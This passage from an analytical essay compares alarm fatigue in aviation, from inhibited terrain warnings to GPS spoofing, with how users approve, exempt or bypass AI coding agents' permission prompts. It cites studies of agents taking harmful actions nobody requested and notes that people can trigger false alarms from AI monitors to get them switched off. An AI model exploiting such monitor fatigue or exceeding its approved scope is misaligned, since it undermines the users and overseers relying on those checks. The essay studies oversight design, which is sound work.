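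Inhibited alerts are only part of Alaska's problem with controlled flight into terrain, in which pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground. Aviation Week counts 24 such crashes among Alaskan commuter and charter flights since 2010, out of 39 in the United States. One of the 24, a 2021 crash at Ketchikan, involved a piston-engined aircraft that did not have to carry TAWS.

The simulation is better evidence than the number of crashes. It indicates that a working warning would probably have come in time on flight 3153, though it doesn't show how much inhibiting warnings raised the risk across all flights.

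### Did the pilots have a choice?

When the NTSB met to adopt its findings, its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, defended the crew's use of the switch. According to the Canadian news site iNFOnews, he said the pilots had no real choice "if they were going to fly at that altitude", because the constant noise would have been horribly distracting.

He was right about the low part of the flight. With the alerts on, the crew would have heard "pull up" for many minutes while they could see they were safe. Frantz warned the same meeting of a cry-wolf effect, so a rule against ever inhibiting the alerts might have left the crew with a warning they no longer believed.

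But the crew also chose the altitude. They had flown the same route at 4,500 feet earlier that morning. A weather model showed nearly saturated air over the accident site from about 1,800 to 5,700 feet, which suggests thick cloud, so they may no longer have been able to fly by eye at 4,500 feet.

The crew could have flown this route on instruments. The Hageland employee who shared responsibility for releasing the flight at first recommended doing so because of rain, but agreed to visual flight after the captain argued that the weather met the standard for it. An instrument flight would have been high enough to clear the mountains, and the TAWS would have been unlikely to sound.

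A pilot on the second Caravan said that instrument flight was very difficult on this route because controllers did not always give clearances promptly. The FAA's inspector for Hageland explained that a crew who lost radio contact before getting permission to approach Togiak would have to circle there and hope to reach another station. The captain's preference for visual flight was understandable and complied with the rules, but he could have flown on instruments instead.

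The crew could also have turned the alerts back on by pressing one button in the last four minutes, as they climbed towards the ridge and the view got worse. Sumwalt's argument does not cover those minutes, because the crew had left the low cruise that made the noise unbearable. The second crew, which had also flown with its alerts inhibited, turned away from the cloud, and this crew could have done the same.

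Hageland had more freedom than its pilots. It could have raised its minimum altitude above 700 feet, but would then have had to cancel flights on days with low cloud. It could also have written a rule for restoring the alerts, which would have cost almost nothing. The FAA was willing to consider exempting individual airlines from the TAWS requirement, but by February 2018 no airline had asked.

The pilots therefore had little choice about silencing the alerts at 600 feet, though they could decide how long to leave them off. The switch's design made that decision easy to miss, and the NTSB asked the FAA to require that alerts not stay inhibited indefinitely.

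### A horn that the crew heard: Helios flight 522

A crew can also fail to act on a warning that is still sounding. On 14 August 2005 a Helios Airways Boeing 737 took off from Larnaca, Cyprus, for Athens with 121 people on board. Engineers had left the cabin pressurisation switch in the manual position after a test, and the pilots missed this in their checks, so the air in the cabin grew thinner as the aircraft climbed.

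At about 12,000 feet a horn sounded to warn of low cabin pressure. On this type of 737 the same horn also sounded on the ground if a crew began the take-off run with the flaps or other controls set wrongly. The pilots mistook it for the take-off warning, although that warning cannot occur in flight. They kept climbing while the captain discussed the problem with the airline by radio. Within minutes both pilots lost consciousness from lack of oxygen. The aircraft flew on autopilot until the fuel ran out, and everyone on board died.

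The horn sounded correctly, and nobody had inhibited it. Frequent false alarms may have contributed, since a pilot who had heard the horn before had most likely heard it on a runway, where it rarely meant that lives were in danger. But the main problem was that the same sound had two meanings, and the crew chose the more familiar one. Lack of oxygen then made it harder for them to notice their mistake.

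Fewer nuisance alerts would have given Hageland's pilots less reason to inhibit their terrain warnings, but would probably not have helped the Helios crew understand what the horn meant. The Helios crew needed a separate signal, and the FAA later required 737s to have warning lights that distinguish low cabin pressure from a wrong take-off setting.

The horn at least made the Helios pilots look for a fault and call for help. A colleague or an engineer on the ground might have recognised the problem in the few minutes they had. If the NTSB is right about flight 3153, its pilots had no such prompt because the equipment that could have given it was switched off.

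## Warnings set off by outside interference: GPS spoofing

The Alaskan pilots inhibited terrain warnings that were based on accurate positions and heights. Since September 2023, airline crews have had another reason to inhibit the same kind of equipment. Military transmitters near war zones broadcast false satellite signals, which can make TAWS sound a "pull up" warning while the aircraft is cruising miles above the ground.

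A warning set off by GPS spoofing is a manipulated warning, because the detector works as designed but on data that someone else has falsified. It counts as a false alarm, although it involves neither a failed part, as on Qantas flight 72, nor an alerting rule unsuited to the flight, as in Alaska. The false-alarm rate depends on people outside the aircraft, who may not know it is there.

### From a false signal to "pull up"

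A GPS receiver calculates position, height and time from faint satellite signals. Jamming drowns out these signals with noise, so the receiver loses its position and the crew usually notices at once. Spoofing replaces the real signals with counterfeit ones. The receiver then calculates a false position, height and time, and passes them to other systems as valid.

OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024) explains how spoofing affects terrain warnings. OPSGROUP, a network of people who work in international flight operations, brought together 950 pilots, controllers, manufacturers and officials for six weeks to study the problem. They found that EGPWS can take its horizontal position from the aircraft's inertial sensors, which need no radio signal, but relies on GPS for height. If spoofing makes that height false, EGPWS still compares it with the stored terrain.

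Suppose an aircraft is cruising at 36,000 feet over hills that rise to 3,000 feet, and the false signals put it at 1,000 feet. The look-ahead function calculates that the hills are 2,000 feet higher than the aircraft and sounds the warning. The pilots' main altimeter, which measures air pressure, still shows 36,000 feet. The older ground proximity checks stay silent because they use the radio altimeter, which GPS spoofing does not affect.

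Spoofing can also suppress a warning that the crew needs. If the false height is well above the true one, the computer calculates that the aircraft has plenty of clearance as it approaches a ridge, and gives no warning. IATA, the airlines' trade association, lists both false and missing "pull up" calls among the possible effects in its *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), so after spoofing a crew has reason to doubt both a warning and the absence of one.

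### Why the fault outlasts the interference

False alerts often come hours after the spoofing, as the aircraft descends towards its destination. Even after the GPS receiver has recovered, the TAWS computer may still hold the wrong position and height.

The receiver can also appear to work normally while storing false data. Each satellite broadcasts its orbital data with a time stamp, which the receiver uses to decide when to replace the data. Spoofed signals often carry a future time, so the receiver may keep the false data because it seems newer than the real data. This does no harm while the receiver is using other satellites, but its calculated position becomes less accurate as those set and the affected ones rise. OPSGROUP calls this scenario plausible and gives a possible example from 1 August 2024, when a United Airlines flight from Delhi to Newark was spoofed early on and its recorded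 track was erratic for the whole journey.

IATA examined about 370,000 flights and found that receivers exposed to interference took more than 30 minutes to recover in a significant number of cases. At 480 knots, an aircraft covers 240 nautical miles in 30 minutes.

Pilots have few ways to clear the fault. Deselecting GPS in the flight management computer keeps the false position out of the navigation calculation but does not protect TAWS, though many pilots believe it does. Some crews restart TAWS by pulling its circuit breaker and pushing it back in. Operators who do this have seen no false warnings later in the flight, although OPSGROUP calls the evidence anecdotal. Manufacturers and authorities have traditionally discouraged it, partly because a pilot may pull the wrong breaker. On some aircraft, such as the A330, the breakers are outside the cockpit. OPSGROUP nevertheless found that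 a sizeable number of crews and operators were already using this reset without official approval.

### How common the interference is

Spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and around 1,500 a day by August. OPSGROUP counted 41,000 affected flights in the month to 15 August. These estimates come from the positions that aircraft broadcast, which do not reveal every case. FlightSafety's *GNSS Interference* cites the FAA for a worldwide average of 900 spoofing reports a day in June 2025. That figure counts reports, not flights, so it doesn't establish a decline.

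IATA's 2026 figures cover all losses of the GPS signal, whatever their cause, and IATA is still developing a way to count spoofing separately. The rate doubled from 28.1 losses per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 56.1 in 2024, then rose slightly to a provisional 57.1 in 2025, or about one loss for every 18 flights.

The problem continued through 2026. In July, Pudhari News' *Aircraft Fake Signals Increasing* (2026) described "Terrain ahead, pull up" as a recurring warning in airline cockpits. On 9 November, interference affected dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands and nearby airspace, according to Noëth's *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands* (2026). None of these figures gives the number of false terrain warnings, so they can't be used to calculate what share of the warnings on affected routes are true.

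Investigators have also found GPS jamming, rather than spoofing, before a fatal crash. On 14 May 2026 a King Air air ambulance hit a mountainside near Ruidoso, New Mexico, killing all four people on board. ABC News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (2026) reports the NTSB's preliminary finding that US military jamming had disrupted the aircraft's GPS. The jamming stopped at a controller's request and resumed after the pilots said they could see the airport and would land visually. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, and the reported findings concern lost navigation, not a terrain warning.

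The jammers near the crash site were there partly to protect civilian aircraft. The army tests spoofing at the nearby White Sands range and placed jammers around the range's edge to drown out the false signals, according to the Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026). Civilian crews therefore lose GPS altogether instead of receiving a false position that looks valid.

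### What the 2024 workgroup found

The workgroup's greatest safety concern was that spoofing undermines terrain warnings. OPSGROUP calls the number of false alerts "astounding" and says flying without a working look-ahead function has become common. The workgroup feared this could undo decades of progress in preventing crashes into terrain.

The false alerts had already made pilots suspicious of terrain warnings and slower to react to them. OPSGROUP warns that pilots may also take genuine alerts less seriously, including those from the older checks, which spoofing doesn't affect. This cry-wolf effect seems to have spread from the unreliable part of TAWS to the reliable part. Some crews also said they had missed other valid warnings among the many messages that spoofing produced.

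OPSGROUP also describes airlines gradually accepting higher risk, and quotes a typical comment from crews: "We see this all the time now, so we stop reporting". An airline that relies on those reports could mistake fewer reports for fewer false warnings.

Nearly 2,000 people, almost all of them pilots, answered the workgroup's survey. About 70% rated their concern about the effect on flight safety as very high or extreme. Three-quarters of respondents had experienced spoofing, but OPSGROUP cautions that this figure doesn't apply to flight crews in general. Pilots who had experienced spoofing were probably more likely to respond, so respondents may also have been more concerned than the average pilot. The findings on slower reactions come from crew reports and the workgroup's analysis, not from measured response times.

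Obeying a false warning can be dangerous. An airliner near its maximum height has little power to spare, and a steep climb can slow it towards a stall. Some crews reported that their speed fell rapidly into the red zone on the display. Controllers described many cases where an unexpected climb brought an aircraft too close to others. TCAS offers less protection during such a climb, because the "pull up" warning switches it to the reduced mode.

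### What crews are told

The GPS Spoofing Workgroup's (2024) main advice is to treat the two parts of TAWS differently. Drawing on crews' best practices and manufacturers' advice, it tells pilots to follow every alert from the older checks immediately, but allows them to inhibit the look-ahead function at cruising altitude if their company's procedures permit it. They may do this either before entering a known spoofing area or after confirming that spoofing is happening.

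Switching off the look-ahead function at 36,000 feet is justified, because no mountain is that high and a false warning could lead pilots into a dangerous climb.

The guidance also covers when to turn the alerts back on, for which Hageland had no rule. Crews should set a reminder to reverse all their changes, and tie it to a place on the route instead of a time, since spoofing can change the aircraft's clock. Before reversing them, they should check that they have left the spoofing area and that the GPS shows the correct date and time, a plausible speed, and a consistent position and height. The guidance suggests waiting for about ten minutes of normal readings. The crew can then restart the TAWS computer if procedures allow.

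Descent is harder, because TAWS may still be using a false height when the crew most needs its warnings. The guidance tells crews to expect false look-ahead alerts and to agree beforehand how they will respond to each type of warning. If they are in cloud and below the altitude that guarantees clearance from terrain, they should normally follow a look-ahead warning even if they think it is probably false, because a needless climb usually does far less harm than hitting a mountain.

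The workgroup also recommended changing the standard response to "pull up", which pilots learn to carry out immediately. Pilots would first pause, perhaps for five seconds, to judge whether the warning makes sense. This could prevent a stall at cruising height, but it uses up time near the ground. On the simulated path of flight 3153, five seconds would have been about a seventh of the time between the first "pull up" of the final climb and the impact.

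IATA's February 2026 advice concentrates on navigation. IATA tells airlines to enforce the manufacturers' procedures. It tells crews to check their position against ground beacons, inertial sensors and the view outside, to confirm their location with a controller before troubleshooting, and to use an approach that does not depend on satellites. It does not list inhibiting TAWS among the recovery measures.

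IATA also wants air traffic services to maintain a separate warning on the ground. The controller's computer compares each aircraft's reported pressure altitude with the minimum safe altitude for the area, and alerts the controller if the aircraft is too low or soon will be. Pressure altitude doesn't come from GPS, so the warning can work even when TAWS has false data or the crew has inhibited it. However, the controller has to pass the warning to the crew in time.

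### When an outsider controls the errors

Operators can learn how far to trust a monitor whose errors are random. A controller who has heard several hundred conflict alerts has a fair idea of how many are true, and can expect next month's alerts to be about as reliable. An outsider who causes false warnings can make the monitor less reliable at particular times and places, so past experience becomes a poor guide.

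Suppose, with invented figures, that an airline's crews hear 1,000 look-ahead warnings in a year:

| Where crews hear the warnings | Warnings | True warnings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| In spoofing areas | 900 | 0 | 0% |
| Elsewhere | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Everywhere | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

A pilot who learns only the overall share of warnings that are true will misjudge warnings both inside and outside the spoofed areas. Pilots who matched their response rate to that share, answering 5% of warnings at random, would leave 47 or 48 of the 50 true ones unanswered, even though all 50 come from places where the equipment works as well as it ever did.

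Pilots who know where spoofing is happening can avoid this mistake by doubting the warnings only there. But OPSGROUP found that the locations and patterns of spoofing can change significantly from week to week, or even day to day.

An outsider can also affect when a monitor is off. Suppose crews inhibit TAWS for a tenth of their flying time. If dangerous moments are spread evenly, they lose about a tenth of its protection. But if the false warnings come mainly when the aircraft is in danger, they may lose nearly all of it. Someone who wanted an aircraft to fly without warnings would not have to disable TAWS if false warnings reliably led the crew to switch it off.

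Spoofing signals that a military unit sends to stop drones can also lead aircraft crews to distrust or inhibit their terrain warnings close to high ground, even if the unit doesn't intend this. OPSGROUP reports that spoofing regularly affects aircraft arriving at Beirut, where the airport lies between the sea and mountains about 10,000 feet high.

People can also deliberately trigger false warnings from AI monitors, so a monitor that rarely gives false alarms in ordinary use may give many when someone is trying to get it switched off.

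### Drones are the usual target

GPS spoofing is weak evidence about deliberate attacks on warnings, because most of it comes from military units trying to confuse drones, guided weapons or ships. IATA also identifies military forces as the main source of deliberate interference that disrupts civil aviation. The workgroup found no direct, targeted attack on a civilian aircraft. So crews' responses show how people react to false warnings caused by outside interference, but not how well an attacker could exploit those reactions.

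Crews can also often recognise the interference. The aircraft's clock may jump, its GPS position may drift away from the inertial sensors' position, or a handheld receiver may show a different position from the aircraft's own receiver. Online maps show where spoofing has recently occurred. A pilot who hears "pull up" at 36,000 feet over the sea, in an area known for spoofing, has little reason to believe it. For such a pilot, spoofing is more like bad weather than an attack, and inhibiting the look-ahead function for that part of the flight is a sensible precaution.

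These clues are much less useful after the aircraft has left the spoofing area. By the time it descends, the clock and the displayed position may be correct while TAWS still holds a false height. A "pull up" warning at 4,000 feet in cloud could be a false alarm caused by spoofing hours earlier or a warning of a real mountain.

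## How users of coding agents treat approval prompts

Permission prompts are the AI monitors most like cockpit warnings, because the person who receives them can also silence them. They also leave a better record, because the provider of a coding agent can count approvals, refusals and changes of settings. Nobody knows how often Alaskan pilots inhibited their terrain alerts on flights that landed safely.

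### An alert for every command

In an example from Anthropic, Claude Code wants to run a project's tests. The prompt shows the command, a four-word description and a notice that the command requires approval. The user can approve it once, approve it and stop further prompts for commands of that form, or refuse it. Some prompts also let the user switch to auto mode.

Because the type of action triggers the prompt, it appears for all the dangerous shell commands and all the harmless ones, so its hit rate and its false-alarm rate are both 100%. With *h* and *f* both equal to 1, the formula for precision becomes

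*precision = p / (p + (1 − p)) = p*

When a coding agent asks for approval of every command, the share of prompts that concern a dangerous command equals the base rate of dangerous commands. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, 999 prompts in 1,000 are nuisance alerts, and the user can find the exception only by reading the prompts. The terrain alerts that Hageland's pilots inhibited at 600 feet were more informative, because they indicated that the ground was close.

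An approval prompt also stops the agent until the user answers, whereas a pilot can keep flying while a "pull up" warning repeats. The quickest way to answer a prompt is to approve it, so approving without reading is the nearest equivalent to ignoring a cockpit warning.

Reading an approval prompt doesn't always tell users what they are authorising. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of permission systems, found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a Python setup script, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

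### Approvals, exemptions and bypass mode

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. It had reported 93% in March. Users approve only 61% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve prompts without thinking.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are inattentive. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user who refused only dangerous commands would approve 99.9% of prompts. OpenAI's Auto-review, which considers each request separately, also approves about 99%. Users may also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring another approach, and changing course takes little effort before the work has started.

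Users' settings are better evidence that they want fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule exempting some shell commands from approval, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic counts 5% who exempt every shell command and another 43% who exempt whole interpreters such as Python or Node. An interpreter runs any program the agent gives it, so exempting Python lets the agent delete files or send data without a prompt. If the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one.

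Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, and that 62% of users have either used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. The 62% figure is a weak measure of disuse because it counts users who once exempted a harmless test command the same as users who remove every prompt.

The "don't ask again" option works like an inhibit switch built into the alert. For a shell command, Claude Code saves the exemption in a settings file and applies it in later sessions on the same project. Like the switch on the Alaskan aircraft, this exemption has no timer. According to Anthropic's documentation, exemptions for file changes expire at the end of the session.

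OpenAI observed similar behaviour among users of Codex, including its own staff. Codex's default mode requires approval for actions outside the sandbox, and Trębacz and colleagues describe three ways in which users respond to the interruptions:

- Some switch to full access, which removes the sandbox's restrictions. The model's training to follow policy remains, but the software no longer enforces any limits.
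- Some write over-broad rules. A sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users allowed every command beginning with "python", and one configuration file always allowed a command that starts Codex in its own bypass mode.
- Some keep the prompts but approve commands without fully understanding them, because they lack expertise, are tired of reviewing, or both.

A provider can identify the first two groups from their settings. The third group is harder to identify because its members have every prompt switched on and their approvals look the same as careful ones.

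These responses sometimes precede damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 of these cases and had approved an uninformative prompt in 31, with some cases counted under both. The 80 cases make up 28% of all the reports, which is close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode, although the two figures cover different products and periods. Like the Alaskan crash records, the reports therefore can't establish how much switching off approval prompts raises the risk.

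### One dangerous command among many prompts

Anthropic tested whether people read permission prompts in an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. It hired them through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, so the researchers knew that the tester should refuse it, and recorded the tester's answer. Only the text had changed, so approving the prompt did no harm.

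The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two stopped a command, which gives the full breakdown:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked** | 137 | 800 |
| **Classifier allowed** | 6 | 110 |

The testers would have added little as a second check, since they refused only six (about 5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. The commands it missed seem to have been harder for people to recognise too.

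Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Two months earlier, in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had simulated reviewers who tire as requests accumulate, and noted that a human study would provide what seemed to be the first measured fatigue curve for this work. Anthropic's two percentages are a start, but they may reflect more than fatigue. Unless the dangerous prompt appeared at a random time, the testers who had passed 50 prompts by then may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the beginning.

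With so many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points. But the result may not apply to ordinary users. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects, so they had nothing of their own at risk and may have assumed that nothing could go wrong. In a survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 82% of developers said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

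Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it sells the product that includes the classifier and published the results when it made auto mode the default. The commands in the test were clearly dangerous, the kind the classifier should be best at recognising. In March Anthropic had been more cautious about the comparison, writing that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. Employees had refused some of the 52 real dangerous actions that Anthropic used to test the classifier, so at least some people catch such commands in their own work.

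Anthropic's evidence from real work is consistent with the experiment but weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen the mode themselves, a model graded the harm, and the sample contained only flagged sessions. If auto mode users do different work, or if their sessions attract more needless flags, the percentages would differ even if both modes prevented harm equally well.

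### When dangerous requests are common

Two independent experiments found much higher refusal rates. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers approved or refused actions by an agent that handled email, documents and purchases. Each person judged 12 requests, six of which broke a restriction the user had set. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), one group of 34 people without software backgrounds had to approve or refuse each of an agent's 18 actions during a simulated day. Seven of those actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

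| Experiment | People | Unsafe requests | Share of unsafe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

The pattern fits the cry-wolf experiments, in which people responded more to alarms that were often true. But the studies differed in more than the base rate. Yan's participants read plain-language descriptions instead of shell commands, and their sessions were short. The dangers also differed. One of the seven unsafe actions in Yan's study was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people allowed. Excluding that call, the group refused about 68% of the unsafe actions.

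Hossain and colleagues also show that people approve dangerous requests even when they aren't tired. Their volunteers made only 12 decisions after two practice trials, and half the requests were unsafe, but volunteers who saw a conventional prompt still approved 55% of the unsafe ones. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asked to send a file it had built from raw invoice rows several steps earlier. The tool and the recipient were both permitted, and even a careful reader of the conventional prompt could not have known where the file's contents came from.

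Unsafe approvals fell to 43.3% in the group that also saw the exact details of the action, and to 32.5% in the group that saw those details plus the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps. When the interface also combined the relevant steps into one statement of the consequence, the rate was 24.2%, although this last improvement could be due to chance. The median time per decision roughly doubled, from 16 seconds with the conventional prompt to 33 with the fullest display, and people approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. Some of what looks like carelessness is therefore a sensible response to prompts that lack the information needed to judge the action.

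### When giving up the prompts is disuse

If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a habitual click takes two seconds, users who refuse 13.6% of dangerous commands stop one about every 7,350 prompts, or roughly every four hours of clicking. Users who read each prompt for 16 seconds and refused 45% of dangerous commands, as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did, would stop one about every 2,200 prompts, but that would take about ten hours.

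Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the agent can damage. A developer whose agent can reach only a copy of a project would lose a few minutes restoring it, and is right to do without prompts. If the agent can reach a customer database, preventing one deletion may be worth far more than ten hours. In that case, even prompts that users mostly approve with little scrutiny are better than none, and removing them without a replacement is disuse.

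Some of the sessions that start in bypass mode probably run in isolated environments, where the setting does little harm, but Anthropic's usage figures don't separate these from the rest. Some of Salerno and colleagues' 18 interviewees said they paid less attention to prompts because a sandbox limited what the agent could do.

Other findings suggest that users don't review actions more closely when the stakes are higher. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The 65 who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm did this more often than the others for six of the seven types of action. Among developers aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared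 with 43% of the rest. This difference persisted after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

### Growing trust and supervision by exception

Users may also turn off approval prompts because they have learned to trust the agent, or because they have found another way to supervise it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) supports the second explanation. New Claude Code users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn runs from a user's message until the agent next stops.

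Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but in a different way. Instead of approving every action in advance, they let it work and step in when something goes wrong. This supervision by exception, similar to a pilot watching the hills in clear weather, would make the missing prompts largely redundant.

There are other possible explanations for these figures. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. It also notes that new users start with prompts switched on, so automatic approval may increase partly because people gradually find the setting they prefer. The most experienced users may also have been unusual from the start. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day.

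Anthropic's published averages don't show whether experienced users interrupt more within each approval mode or only use automatic approval more often. Suppose that experience changes only the share of sessions with automatic approval, from 20% to 40%, and that sessions in both modes have equally many turns. To raise interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns with automatic approval but only 1% of turns with prompts. If the real difference between the modes is smaller, experienced users must also be interrupting more within each mode.

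Users seem to interrupt coding agents mostly to redirect the work. In Anthropic's data, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five most common reasons was specifically to stop something dangerous. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervened when the agent misunderstood the task, but only 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

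This matches how users divide the work with agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and estimated that users make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction leads to about ten actions on average. A user who considers commands the agent's responsibility has reason to study a plan and then approve the commands with little scrutiny. But an agent can do serious damage while carrying out an approved plan. In the case where a user wanted old branches cleaned up, the request was reasonable, but the agent's decision to delete the shared copies was dangerous.

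Supervision by exception also depends on the user noticing the exception. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. Participants readily caught mistakes that made a check fail, but they often missed defects that no check revealed, while remaining highly confident in the result. Users may also notice a visible mistake too late to stop it, because in bypass mode a deletion can finish before anyone has read the command.

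Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave coding agents more autonomy made up for fewer prompts by using other safeguards. Higher autonomy was associated with more approval without close review in 48 of the 77 combinations of work and action type they tested, and with greater use of safeguards in none of 110 comparisons. While 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, only 20% said they logged or audited its actions. These figures are self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general.

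Trust explains some of the change, but it fits part of the evidence poorly. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 32% of respondents said they watched the agent less closely after it had performed reliably several times. If general trust were the main cause, developers who check the agent's code carefully should also read its prompts carefully. But in Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who checked the code carefully often approved some type of action without close review, not significantly fewer than the 67% of other developers.

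About a third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and 21% said they approved by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but said the requests were so similar that "I stopped caring". Another approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or time pressure, so software should not treat them as a preference for future decisions.

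### Data that could separate the explanations

Fatigue, trust or both could explain the decline from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment. A tester who has answered 50 harmless prompts may be tired of needless interruptions, but may also have come to trust the agent after seeing it propose only harmless actions. Separating the two explanations requires an experiment that changes the number of prompts without changing the agent's behaviour.

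Two groups could watch the same agent carry out the same 100 harmless actions, with one group approving all 100 and the other only ten. Both would then see the same dangerous command. If needless prompts cause the inattention, the group with 100 prompts should refuse it less often. If trust in the agent causes it, the groups should respond alike, because they have seen the same record. Two other measurements would help:

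| Measurement | If prompts wear users down | If users trust the agent more | If users supervise by exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of a dangerous command after 100 prompts, compared with ten | Fewer | About the same | About the same |
| Attention to prompts after the agent makes an obvious mistake | Little change | Rises, then fades as trust returns | Little change, but more interruptions |
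| Response to a simulated dangerous action in bypass mode | Few interruptions | Few interruptions | Many interruptions |

Yan's experiment comes closest to the first test. In a second group of 44 people, a model approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten to the participant. Seven of those ten were unsafe, compared with seven of 18 in the group that decided on all 18 actions. Fewer needless prompts didn't make people more vigilant. The second group refused 54% of the unsafe actions, while the other group refused 60%. But the people who decided on all 18 spent less than two and a half minutes on their decisions, too short to wear anyone down, and even they faced far more unsafe requests than a programmer does.

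Providers could do much of the remaining research with records they already hold. Anthropic could follow the same users over time instead of comparing new users with experienced ones, and report interruptions separately for sessions with and without prompts. It could also check whether users spend longer reading prompts after the agent makes a mistake. To learn whether using bypass mode is disuse or a sensible choice, it would need to compare harm across all sessions, including those its safety systems never flagged, and record whether the agent worked in a sandbox or on a live system.

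## When the organisation turns a warning down

When an organisation turns a monitor down, it does so for everyone the monitor protects, whereas a programmer who starts an agent in bypass mode gives up the prompts only for that session. Most of the people affected by the organisation's decision never hear about it. The organisation may have good reasons, since its staff or customers may be dealing with false alarms every day.

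### Retuning, narrowing and disabling

Retuning a monitor changes how much evidence of danger triggers a warning or a block. A provider can raise a threshold, require a second reading, or retrain a classifier. Narrowing keeps the same rule but applies it to fewer places, people or situations. Disabling turns the monitor off.

Retuning a warning usually loses some hits, and nobody can know how many without testing, so the organisation should have measured the loss. Narrowing a warning cuts its hit rate to zero in the excluded cases. That needs no measurement, but something else has to cover those cases.

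When a warning is disabled, it matters most who made the decision. A manager who hears complaints about an alarm every week may bear little of the loss from an accident, and so may switch off a warning worth keeping. The three questions are worth asking about any of these changes, because narrowing a monitor's coverage too far has nearly the same effect as disabling it.

### Guam, 1997

The minimum safe altitude warning alerts controllers, on screen and by sound, when an aircraft is too low. IATA wants ground-based alerts of this kind kept as a backup against GPS interference. The FAA installed the warning at Guam in 1990 to cover everything within 55 nautical miles of the radar. In 1993 it prepared new software that suppressed every alert within 54 nautical miles. That left only a ring one nautical mile wide, less than 4% of the original area. Guam is about 30 miles long, so the ring lay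 far out over the sea.

The NTSB's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000) reports that FAA representatives described the change as a temporary way to reduce nuisance warnings. The Guam facility proposed it and the regional office approved it, but the FAA could not document the specific reasons. The NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997) adds that staff reportedly had an unwritten agreement to use the setting only until they found a better solution.

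The software went into use in February 1995. An FAA evaluation that July noted the inhibition but classed it as information only, because the FAA had no established policy for operating the warning. That classification meant nobody had to follow it up. New software in April 1996 kept the same setting, and a second evaluation a year later didn't mention it.

On 6 August 1997 Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747 with 254 people on board, approached Guam at night through rain showers. The radio beam that guides aircraft down the correct slope was out of service, and the captain, who was tired, descended too early. The aircraft hit high ground about three miles from the airport, and 228 people died.

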